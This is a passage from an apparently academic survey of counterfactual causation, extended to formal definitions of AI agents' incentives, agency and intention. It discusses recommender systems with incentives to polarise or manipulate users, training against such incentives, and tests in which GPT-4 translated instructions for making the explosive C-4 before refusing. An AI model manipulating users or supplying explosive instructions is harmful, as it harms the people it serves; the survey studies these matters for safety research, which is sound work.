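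Hartry Field, who supervised the dissertation, suggested that Merlin might dislike casting spells and have made an exception only because he badly wanted a frog. The nearest alternative might then be that he casts no spell at all. Coady replies that the relevant event is essentially a spell cast by someone with that desire and reluctance, and that a sufficiently fragile version of the effect would not have happened without it. But Morgana's spell would have produced the same frog at the same moment, so it is hard to see how the effect would have differed.

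Yablo's Smart Rock is a bigger problem for Coady. It would have shattered the bottle in exactly the same way without Suzy's throw, so no version of the shattering depends on her throw, and Coady would have to call the case overdetermination. He holds that redundant causes in such cases are not genuine causes, at least not separately. Suzy's throw would therefore not have caused the shattering, even though hers was the only rock that touched the bottle.

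In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott accepts that people call the preempting event a cause in familiar stories, but argues that they are mistaken. Scientists compare treated and untreated groups because they are looking for what makes a difference to an outcome, and he thinks a definition of causation should keep the link between causing an outcome and making a difference to it. He also ran experiments showing that people don't always favour the preempting event. About 40 people rated each story from 1 ("strongly agree" that the event was a cause) to 7 ("strongly disagree").

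| Story | Preempting event | Backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | The first rock shatters a window | A second rock is just behind it | 2.24 |
| Soccer | A storm ends a match while John is winning easily, so he wins under the rules | John would soon have scored the last goal he needed | 4.62 |
| War | Little attacks Big | Big was about to invade Little | 5.02 |
| Hotel coupon | Fred returns a drinks coupon, which the receptionist gives to a new guest | The receptionist has plenty of others | 5.59 |
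| Baseball | A fielder catches a ball heading towards the moon | Gravity would have brought it down | 5.80 |

All five means differed significantly from the neutral rating of 4. Northcott argues that the stories have the same relevant structure, so some of the judgments must be errors. He suggests that people use a shortcut and assume that an event that would normally produce an effect did produce it, which is usually right because backups are rare. When a story makes the effect seem inevitable, as in the baseball case, people stop using the shortcut and judge correctly. He calls the evidence for this explanation preliminary and acknowledges that the results fit the opposite view equally well, that the meteorite judgment is right and the others are errors.

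The five stories are also less alike than Northcott suggests. The receptionist hands out another coupon only if Fred doesn't return his, so the hotel story has the same equations as the switch. Gravity keeps the ball from reaching the moon whether or not anyone catches it, so the baseball story has the same equations as the antidote in unpoisoned coffee. People denied causation most firmly in these two stories, which resemble cases where many people already deny it. The war story is closer to the meteorites, because Little's attack starts the war before Big can. Its rating of 5.02 does support Northcott, although people asked what "caused" a war may be thinking about who was to blame.

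*A question of detail* (2021) reports other experiments on preemption, which favour a position nearer to Coady's. When the researchers asked about an outcome in general terms, people judged that it would have happened anyway, yet they still called the action a cause. When the researchers asked about the specific event, happening as it did, people's counterfactual judgments matched their choice of cause. This suggests that ordinary speakers often have fragile events in mind, though it doesn't help with the Smart Rock case. In some scenarios, people also often chose the preempted action as a cause, so they agree less about preemption than philosophers have tended to assume.

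### Several concepts, or a different starting point

If people's judgments don't follow one rule, they may be using more than one concept. Hall's division between dependence and production is the best-known proposal of this kind. Northcott objects that a pluralist can explain any pair of conflicting judgments by assigning them to different concepts, which is ad hoc without a reason for the assignment. Hall has a reason in cases of double prevention, because he can point to whether a process connects the two events. A reason is harder to find for the switch and the trainee, because a process connects each of them to its effect and neither effect depends on them, so they are alike under both of Hall's concepts.

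Beckers proposes to start from what the concept of causation is for. Under most definitions, we ignore the backup in some way and then apply the but-for test. He observes that researchers have argued at length about how to ignore the backup, but have almost never asked why anyone should care what would have happened without it. He names a 2017 chapter by Hitchcock as one of the few exceptions.

His own answer is that causal claims help people learn and communicate causal models. He proves that if one variable depends on another under some intervention, the graph must contain a path of arrows from the second to the first. A person who hears that Suzy's throw caused the shattering therefore learns something about how the variables are connected. We are also seldom certain of every detail of a model, so in 2025 he defined causation in terms of dependence in simplified versions of the model.

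The method avoids what Glymour complained about, which was choosing a definition to fit a list of stories. The resulting definition gives almost the same verdicts as Beckers's earlier one, but Beckers devised both, and both count the switch as a cause, so their similarity doesn't show that two independent methods agree. Someone who started from a different purpose could reach a different definition.

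Deciding what to do is one such purpose, and the but-for test is enough for it. If Suzy wants the bottle broken and knows that Billy is about to break it, she doesn't need to throw. She can tell this by comparing what will happen if she throws with what will happen if she doesn't, taking Billy's rock into account in both cases. But the bottle's owner, who wants to know afterwards which child broke it, needs a concept that distinguishes Suzy's rock from Billy's.

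## Definitions of incentive and of agent, 2019–2026

People who build automated decision-makers also often need to know more than which decision is best, such as whether a system that recommends posts has a reason to change its users' opinions. Since 2019 a group of researchers, many at the AI company DeepMind, has used causal models to define which variables an agent has an incentive to influence and which systems are agents. Their definitions use counterfactuals, though they don't mention actual causation, so a backup cause or a second sufficient cause might affect them too.

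### The content recommender

A structural causal influence model is a structural causal model in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what the agent can observe. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. Let D be 1 if it shows political posts and 0 if it shows apolitical ones, let O be 1 if the user's opinions become polarised, and let U be the number of clicks. The following equations, with invented numbers, fit their description:

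- O = D
- U = 4 + 2O + D

Political posts get 7 clicks and apolitical ones get 4, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. To find how many of the three extra clicks come from the change in opinion, we can suppose that the user sees the political posts but has the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Then O is 0 and D is 1, so U is 5 instead of 7. Two of the three extra clicks therefore depend on polarising the user.

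This supposition is a nested counterfactual, because it places the result of one counterfactual (the opinions after apolitical posts) inside another. Everitt and colleagues write it as U with the subscript X_d, meaning the utility when X has the value it would have had under decision d and the actual decision otherwise stays in place. They use it to define an instrumental control incentive:

- There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U_{X_d} differs from the expected value of U, given what the agent observes.

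The definition does not specify which decision d to use. An earlier version in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) requires only that some alternative decision makes a difference in some situation the agent might face. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion because the two values, 5 and 7, differ.

Carey and colleagues corrected a definition from 2019, under which an agent had an incentive on any variable it would benefit from controlling. By that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The nested counterfactual avoids this result because X_d is the same as X when the decision can't affect X.

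A response incentive concerns the opposite direction, from the world to the decision:

- There is a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the example, race affects which school an applicant attends, school affects grades, and gender affects neither. An optimal predictor must use the school, so there is a response incentive on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change the prediction.

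Redundant information can hide a response incentive. Suppose the predictor sees two records that each name the applicant's school. One optimal policy uses only the first record and another uses only the second, so there is no response incentive on either record, although every optimal policy must use at least one. This matters little for fairness, because an intervention on race or school changes both records, so the response incentives on race and school remain.

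### Having and admitting an incentive

A model *has* an incentive if its equations and probabilities satisfy the definition. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. A designer who finds no such path can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing the equations.

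They use this result to redesign the recommender, rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions rather than for actual clicks. If M stands for those opinions, with M = 0, the utility becomes U = 4 + 2M + D. No path now leads from the posts through the user's new opinions to the utility, so the incentive is gone. With these numbers, though, political posts still score 5 and apolitical ones 4, so the recommender keeps showing political posts and polarising the user, now as a side effect.

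### Three tests

Three small models, not taken from the papers, show how the definition applies to the difficult cases. Each has a decision D and two variables, X1 and X2, that D affects. To test a variable, we keep D at 1 and reset the variable to the value it would have had if D had been 0. If the reset changes the utility, this indicates an incentive, provided that D = 1 is the only optimal decision.

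| Model | Utility with D = 1 | After resetting X1 | After resetting X2 | After resetting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: X1 = D; X2 = D; U = X1 ∨ X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup: X1 = D; X2 = ¬X1; U = X1 ∨ X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch with a bonus: X1 = D; X2 = ¬D; U = (X1 ∨ X2) + 0.1D | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the overdetermination model, the agent gets 1 if it chooses D = 1 and nothing otherwise. All of this benefit comes through X1 and X2, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive on either, because each is enough without the other. Suppose that a recommender's posts make users both angry and anxious, and that either feeling is enough to keep them clicking. The definition then implies that the recommender has no incentive to make users angry and none to make them anxious. The but-for test fails in the same way when two fires are each enough to cause the damage,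 because it counts neither as a cause.

There is an incentive on the pair, since resetting both variables reduces the utility to 0. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends the definition to sets of variables so that it can detect such incentives. But the modeller has to test the right set. A modeller who worries only about angry users and tests only that variable will not detect the incentive.

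In the backup model, X2 takes over if X1 fails, so both decisions give a utility of 1. There is therefore no incentive on X1, which seems right because the agent has no reason to prefer either decision. There is no incentive on X2 either. Resetting X2 would reduce the utility to 0 if the agent had chosen D = 0, but the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, and D = 1 is also optimal.

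The third model is more troublesome. The agent gets 1 through X1 or X2 whatever it decides, so its only reason to choose D = 1 is the bonus of 0.1. Yet the definition finds an incentive on X1, because resetting X1 reduces the utility from 1.1 to 0.1. The reset sets X1 to 0 and leaves X2 at 0, its value when D = 1, and neither decision produces this combination. Halpern's 2015 definition counts switches as causes for the same reason.

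The result depends on which variable controls X2. If X2 = ¬X1 instead of ¬D, each decision has the same consequences as before, but resetting X1 now opens the other route, so the utility stays at 1.1 and the incentive disappears.

Whether the incentive on X1 is a mistake depends on the definition's purpose. Everitt and colleagues explain the definition by asking whether the agent would care about X if it could influence X separately from everything else, and in this sense the result is correct. But Carey also describes the incentive as showing whether an agent's policy is "chosen to manipulate part of its environment", and this agent chose its policy for the bonus. Everitt and colleagues mention that an existing account of intention includes only the variables that determine what an optimal agent does, which would be closer to Carey's description.

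Definitions of incentive avoid the conflict that switches and preempting assassins create for definitions of actual causation. Suppose a trainee assassin wants the victim dead, knows that the supervisor will otherwise shoot, and receives a small bonus for firing. The trainee's shot caused the death, but the trainee's only reason to fire was the bonus. The bonus is also the only reason for the agent with the switch to act. A definition of incentive can therefore treat the two cases alike, just by comparing what happens under each decision. Resetting both routes together gives the right answer in all three models in the table.

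The graph criterion flags X1 and X2 in every model, because each lies on a path from D to U. Only one of these six flags corresponds to an incentive that the model has, but the other five aren't errors, because the criterion identifies incentives that are possible given the graph. For the same reason, overdetermination can't make the criterion miss a variable, though it can make the definition miss one. For someone trying to prevent manipulation, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed incentive, so the graph criterion is the safer test even though it is cruder.

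### Variables that always change together

The equations can also be hard to learn. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman imagine a game company whose system chooses opponents for new players. In the game, a sword and an expensive mace are equally useful. A new player who loses to an expert using the mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. To stop the system from exploiting the overrating, the company redesigns it to predict what players would buy if their opinions of the weapons had not changed.

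In the data, a player's opinion and skill always change together. The system may learn that opinion leads to purchases, in which case the redesign works. But it may equally well learn that skill leads to purchases, in which case it will predict that players who saw the mace will buy it regardless of their opinion of it, and will keep matching them with experts who use maces.

The overdetermination model has the same problem. Since X1 and X2 both equal D, the agent's decisions can't show what happens when only one of them is 1. Four equations fit the data: U = X1, which implies an incentive on X1 alone; U = X2, which implies one on X2 alone; U = X1 ∨ X2, which implies one on neither; and U = X1 ∧ X2, which implies one on both. Only an experiment that separates the two variables can show which equation is right.

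In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who proposed the definition agreed that an agent may influence a variable on which it has no incentive, as a side effect of pursuing its goal. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Carey later defined *impact incentives*, which cover influence on a variable whether it helps the agent or is only a side effect.

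The definition has already shaped training methods. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train agents so that they have no incentive to control a "delicate" part of their environment. Overdetermination makes success harder to check. If the delicate variable is one of two sufficient routes to the agent's goal, there is no incentive to control it under the definition even before anyone changes the training, so the absence of an incentive doesn't show that the method worked. Checking that no path runs through the variable is a stricter test.

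### Agents as systems that adapt

So far the modeller has stated which variable is the agent's decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find this out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

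Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The table shows the better choice after changes to the ice and the cheese.

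| | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.75 | Right | Left |
| Mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.25 | Left | Right |

If the mouse learns of these changes and adjusts its choice to them, it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each ordinary variable a second variable, called its mechanism, that sets how it depends on others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for its utility is the probable location of the cheese, and the mechanism for its decision is its policy. An experimenter could change the ice or the cheese for many rounds in a row and see what the mouse learns to do.

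Arrows between mechanisms then show what the policy adapts to. The mouse's policy adapts to both the ice and the cheese. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position made no difference to finding cheese, so position matters to it only as a means. It would still adapt to the cheese if finding cheese had no further consequences, but not if its choices had no effect on where it went. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that meets both of these last conditions *terminal*. Their algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out.

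### Testing every setting

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows in a causal graph by a procedure called leave-one-out discovery. To test whether W directly affects V, an experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. The experimenter repeats this for every setting of the other variables and draws an arrow from W to V if the distribution changes in at least one setting.

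This procedure detects an influence even when a backup masks it. In the backup model, X1 = D, X2 = ¬X1 and U = X1 ∨ X2, so the agent always gets 1. If we reverse the effect of D on X1, so that X1 = ¬D, the agent still gets 1 and has no reason to adapt. But some of the experiments fix X2 at 0. The utility is then X1, so reversing the effect of D changes the best decision from 1 to 0. An agent that optimises its utility will adapt, and the algorithm will find it. The backup model therefore contains an agent that has no incentive on either variable, which is a sensible result.

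The 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition also considered settings that did not occur, which led it to count loading an unfired gun as a cause of death. Considering such settings is less of a problem here, because an arrow in a graph represents a possible influence rather than the cause of a particular event. Loading the gun could affect whether the prisoner dies, so an arrow from the loading to the death is correct.

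Testing every setting takes many experiments. The mouse model has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms. Even if each of the six had only two values, an experimenter would need to test 2⁵ = 32 settings of the other five to find what affects one variable, and 192 settings for all six. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist, though they usually need extra assumptions.

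Under this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that results.

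Once the training process is included, the definition implies that the redesigned recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, even though the 2021 graph shows no incentive to influence them. The recommender's reward comes from a model that predicts clicks, and engineers commonly build such models from past data about users. If recommended posts changed people's opinions in a different way, the data would change, which would change the predictions and, in turn, the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphs like the 2021 one are reliable only when the mechanisms of all the non-decision variables are independent of other mechanisms.

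Their algorithm also has known failures. If a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. If an agent's decision can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy, the algorithm fails to recognise the first agent as an agent. Its labels also depend on the choice of variables, since leaving out a utility makes the algorithm label the variables that directly affect it as utilities.

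### A standby device

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who act for their own reasons while someone else stands ready to make them act that way if they show signs of doing otherwise. Lewis's neuroscientist, who would have taken control of Jones but never needed to, is an example of someone standing ready. Frankfurt argued that people in this situation could be responsible for what they did although they could not have done anything else. A similar device can be used to test the definition of an agent.

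Suppose the mouse goes right because the cheese is probably there, and a device in its brain would force it to go right if it started to choose left. The ice and the cheese stay as they are, so the device never acts.

If the model leaves out the device, the device stays on during all the experiments. The mouse then goes right wherever the experimenter puts the cheese, so no arrow leads into its policy and the algorithm finds no agent. Yet the mouse chose to go right just as it would have without the device. The device was only an idle backup when the mouse made that choice, but it changed the algorithm's result, as an idle backup changes the result of the but-for test in cases of preemption.

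If the model includes a mechanism for whether the device is on, some of the experiments switch the device off. In those experiments the mouse follows the cheese, and the algorithm finds the agent. So the definition works despite the device, as long as the modeller knows about it.

But testing every setting also finds agents where there are none. For example, the rock in the pipe could have a machine next to it that is switched off but able to reshape the rock to fit a pipe of any width. In some of the experiments, the machine is switched on. The rock then adapts to the pipe, and the algorithm labels the rock's size as a decision.

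One could test each system only with its device in its actual state. Then the rock correctly fails to qualify, but so does the mouse. Let N be 1 for the mouse if its device is on, and 1 for the rock if its machine is off. Both systems then have the same equation:

- If N = 0, the system adopts whatever policy is best.
- If N = 1, the system keeps its present policy.

In both cases N is actually 1, and the present policy happens to be the best one. As with the antidote and the lightning, a definition that uses only these equations and values must count both the mouse and the rock as agents, or neither.

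A more detailed model can distinguish the mouse from the rock. It adds a variable for the direction the mouse is inclined to take before the device has any effect. This inclination follows the cheese even while the device is on, but nothing about the rock follows the width of the pipe while the machine is off. The experimenter can then keep N at 1 and check whether the inclination adapts. The extra variable has the same role as the one for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, which distinguished her throw from Billy's.

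None of this contradicts Kenton and colleagues' proof that their algorithm is correct, because the proof assumes that agents choose the best policy after every change to the mechanisms, and a mouse with the device switched on does not. The example challenges adaptation as a definition of agency, but not the algorithm's performance on systems that are free to adapt.

### Measuring goal-directedness

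MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a mechanism. An experimenter can draw the same causal structure with or without mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. They also object that the algorithm classifies each system as an agent or not, when agency seems to come in degrees.

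Their alternative measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. In a simpler mouse example, the mouse can tell whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. A random guess gives each choice a probability of one half, so its average log-probability is −0.69. A model of a mouse that wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time averages −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

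The standby device does not affect this score, because the measure depends only on what the mouse does in its usual surroundings. But for the same reason, the measure fails on the rock. If the rock could have been any of several sizes and has the size that best blocks the pipe, the goal of blocking the pipe predicts its size perfectly, so the rock gets the maximum score. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure of actual behaviour for this reason.

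The measure also does not reliably distinguish goals from side effects. In the switch with a bonus, the agent always chooses D = 1, so X1 is always 1, and assuming that the agent wants X1 predicts its behaviour as well as assuming that it wants the bonus. The score with respect to X1 is therefore the maximum, 0.69. A variable that copied D and had no effect on the utility would score just as high. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can confuse real goals with others that merely fit the usual behaviour, and suggest applying it to how a system behaves after interventions. That would reintroduce counterfactuals and the problem posed by the standby device.

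Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use adaptation differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents their theorem about agents that are told of each change to their environment and respond with a new policy. An agent's regret is how much less utility its policy achieves than the best one available. If the regret is small after every change to a single part of the environment, then for almost all models that meet certain conditions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The approximation becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

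The theorem implies that a system that adapts well has a causal model, but not that a system that fails to adapt lacks one. When the cheese moves and the device keeps the mouse going right, the mouse's regret is large, so the theorem doesn't apply to the mouse. The standby device is therefore a counterexample to a definition that makes adaptation necessary for agency, but not to the theorem.

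## Definitions of intention, 2018–2026

An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable and still act for another reason, as the agent with the switch did when it chose its route only for the bonus. Definitions of intention are meant to identify the reason an agent acted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises that definition for structural causal influence models. Both definitions compare an action with its alternatives, so a backup might cause the same problem for them as for the but-for test.

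### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants Rufus dead because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

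The simple idea fails if Louis wants them both dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the idea implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of variables:

- An agent *intends to affect* a variable by doing *a* if the variable belongs to a set with the following property: if everything in the set kept the value that *a* gives it, some alternative action would be at least as good as *a*. No smaller part of the set may have this property.

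When Louis wants both deaths, the set contains both. When he wants only Rufus dead, Rufus's death is enough by itself, so the requirement that the set be minimal excludes Sibella's.

The modeller chooses the *reference set* of alternatives. Suppose a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1 and can fund either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics. Either programme costs 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. If the five schools were guaranteed, switching to the second programme would yield 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intends to affect only the schools. If the only alternative in the reference set is to do nothing, the philanthropist intends to affect both, because guaranteeing only the schools or only the clinics would not make doing nothing as good as the first programme.

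Whether the definition counts an outcome as intended also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form a minimal set, and the definition implies that the student doesn't intend to get the job. If the model adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the definition implies that the student does intend to get the job. The accomplishment and the job now form a minimal set, because if only one were guaranteed, the student would still study to get the other.

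Under a second definition, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the definition sounds odd when success is unlikely. They would rather say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize.

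Ward and colleagues found two faults in this second definition. It can include an outcome the agent can't influence, and it can leave out the outcome that explains the agent's choice. Suppose a recommender gets utility when a user watches its videos, and more when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The recommender chooses videos to keep the user watching and can't make anyone fall asleep. Because sleep is the best possible outcome, the definition implies that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake.

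### Guaranteeing the outcome under another policy

Ward and colleagues initially define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not change his mind, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

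The full definition compares policies and takes account of chance. A *setting* fixes the value of every exogenous variable, including everything random. An agent that follows policy π *intentionally causes* the outcome of a variable O in setting *e* if we can choose some variables, including O, and a set of settings for each one, with *e* among the settings for O, such that:

- for some policy π̂ in the reference set, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with each chosen variable fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value it would have under π];
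- the inequality fails if we remove any of the chosen variables or settings.

To explain why settings matter, Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal is lost and a submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy doesn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy had sent. The definition gives the same result, because a minimal set of settings leaves out those where the signal is lost. Guaranteeing the outcome in them would add nothing to the value of another policy.

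The definition also gives sensible answers in two models that were problems for instrumental control incentives. In the first, D = 1 produces both X1 and X2, and either is enough for a utility of 1. Guaranteeing X1 makes D = 0 just as good as D = 1, so the agent intends X1, and it intends X2 for the same reason. In the second, the switch with a bonus, guaranteeing X1 leaves the utility of D = 0 at 1, below the 1.1 from D = 1, so the agent doesn't intend X1.

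Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, by Halpern's 2015 definition, in the agent's own model of the world. An old philosophical example shows why the agent's model matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he doesn't intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

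They also state the corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome would be the same whatever policy the agent followed. This correctly excludes the sleeping user, but also seems to exclude deaths that a backup killer would have caused if the agent had not.

### An assassin with an unreliable backup

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the definition to preemption. An assassin assigns a utility of 1 to the victim's death, and shooting lowers the assassin's utility by 0.05. If the assassin doesn't shoot, a backup will, and the backup succeeds with probability 0.9. The assassin can't tell in advance whether the backup would succeed.

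| | Shoot | Refrain | Refrain, with the death guaranteed where the backup would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup would succeed (probability 0.9) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup would fail (probability 0.1) | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Shooting is better than refraining. If the death were guaranteed in the settings where the backup would fail, refraining would be better than shooting, so the assassin intentionally causes the death in those settings. Guaranteeing the death in the settings where the backup would succeed changes nothing, because the victim dies there anyway. The definition therefore implies that the assassin did not intentionally cause the death if he shot the victim dead when the backup would have succeeded. The same numbers apply to symmetric overdetermination if the second gunman fires at the same moment as the assassin and hits with probability 0.9.

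This looks like the failure of the but-for test again. The assassin wanted the victim dead, took aim and fired, and the bullet killed the victim. The assassin's beliefs and desires are the same whether or not the backup would have succeeded, so it is strange for the intention to depend on that. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) adopts Antony Duff's account of intention in law, which avoids this dependence. On Duff's account, someone acts with the intention of producing a result if they want it, believe the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. The assassin meets all three conditions in every setting.

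A defender can reply that the definition is about the agent's reasons for acting. The only advantage of shooting was that the victim would die in the 10% of cases where the backup would fail. An assassin who knew that the backup would succeed would not shoot, and would save the 0.05. Deaths that would have happened anyway gave the assassin no reason to shoot, just as submarines that enter minefields by chance give the spy no reason to send a signal.

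The definition treats the spy and the assassin alike because both outcomes would have happened anyway. But the assassin's bullet killed the victim, whereas the submarine entered the minefield by chance, not because of the spy's signal. The definition therefore explains why the assassin fired, but it is wrong about what the assassin intentionally caused. A possible repair is to require that the agent intend the outcome in at least one setting and that the decision actually cause it in the present one. This gives the right answer for the assassin, the submarine and the sleeping user. However, the definition of intention then depends on a definition of actual causation, which is disputed in cases of switches and preempting assassins.

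### What if it matters who killed the victim?

Another suggested repair is to add a variable S that records who killed the victim, with S = 1 if the backup did. Adding S does not help by itself, because the assassin's utility doesn't depend on it. If the assassin instead loses 0.3 of the fee when the backup does the killing, shooting still yields 0.95.

| What we guarantee if the assassin refrains | Expected utility of refraining |
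|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 |
| The victim's death | 0.73 |
| That the backup is not the killer | 0 |
| Both, but only where the backup would succeed | 0.90 |
| Both, in every setting | 1.00 |

Refraining becomes as good as shooting only if we guarantee the death in every setting and guarantee that the backup is not the killer in settings where the backup would have succeeded. The assassin therefore intentionally causes the death in every setting, as most people would expect.

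This example also refutes the corollary. If the backup would have succeeded, the victim dies whatever the assassin does, but the assassin still intentionally causes the death under Ward and colleagues' definition. Their proof relies on the but-for test, assuming that the outcome would have been different under the alternative policy with nothing else held fixed. When the definition also fixes S at 0, guaranteeing the death can make a difference even though the victim would have died anyway.

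The theorem holds, but with a corrected proof. Halpern's definition lets us hold S at 0, and the death then depends on the shot. More generally, an outcome in a minimal set must depend on the decision when the other guaranteed variables are held fixed, since otherwise guaranteeing it would be superfluous. The corollary does not follow, because a decision can be an actual cause of something that would have happened anyway.

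Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reached a similar conclusion about one of Frankfurt's stories, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They hold that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black was certain to succeed. Their definition gives this result if, for example, Jones finds shooting someone more unpleasant than poisoning them. But if Jones cares only about Smith's death, poisoning Smith is no better for him than not poisoning him, because Smith dies either way, and the definition implies that Jones intends nothing by the poisoning.

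### Inferring intention from behaviour

Researchers often don't know an AI system's utility function or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes its policy when we guarantee the outcome, instead of comparing utilities. They prove that the two versions agree if the system follows the best policy after every intervention and drops its original policy whenever another becomes equally good.

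Ward and colleagues applied this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and kept going right, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible.

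Researchers also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to its prompt saying that an outcome was guaranteed. When a user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead, which is evidence that it had intended the user to get help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

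The definition gave a doubtful result in a third test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, they say, the intention may have been real.

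The added sentence was meant to change only whether the outcome was guaranteed, but it also gave GPT-4 information. This problem is hard to avoid with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

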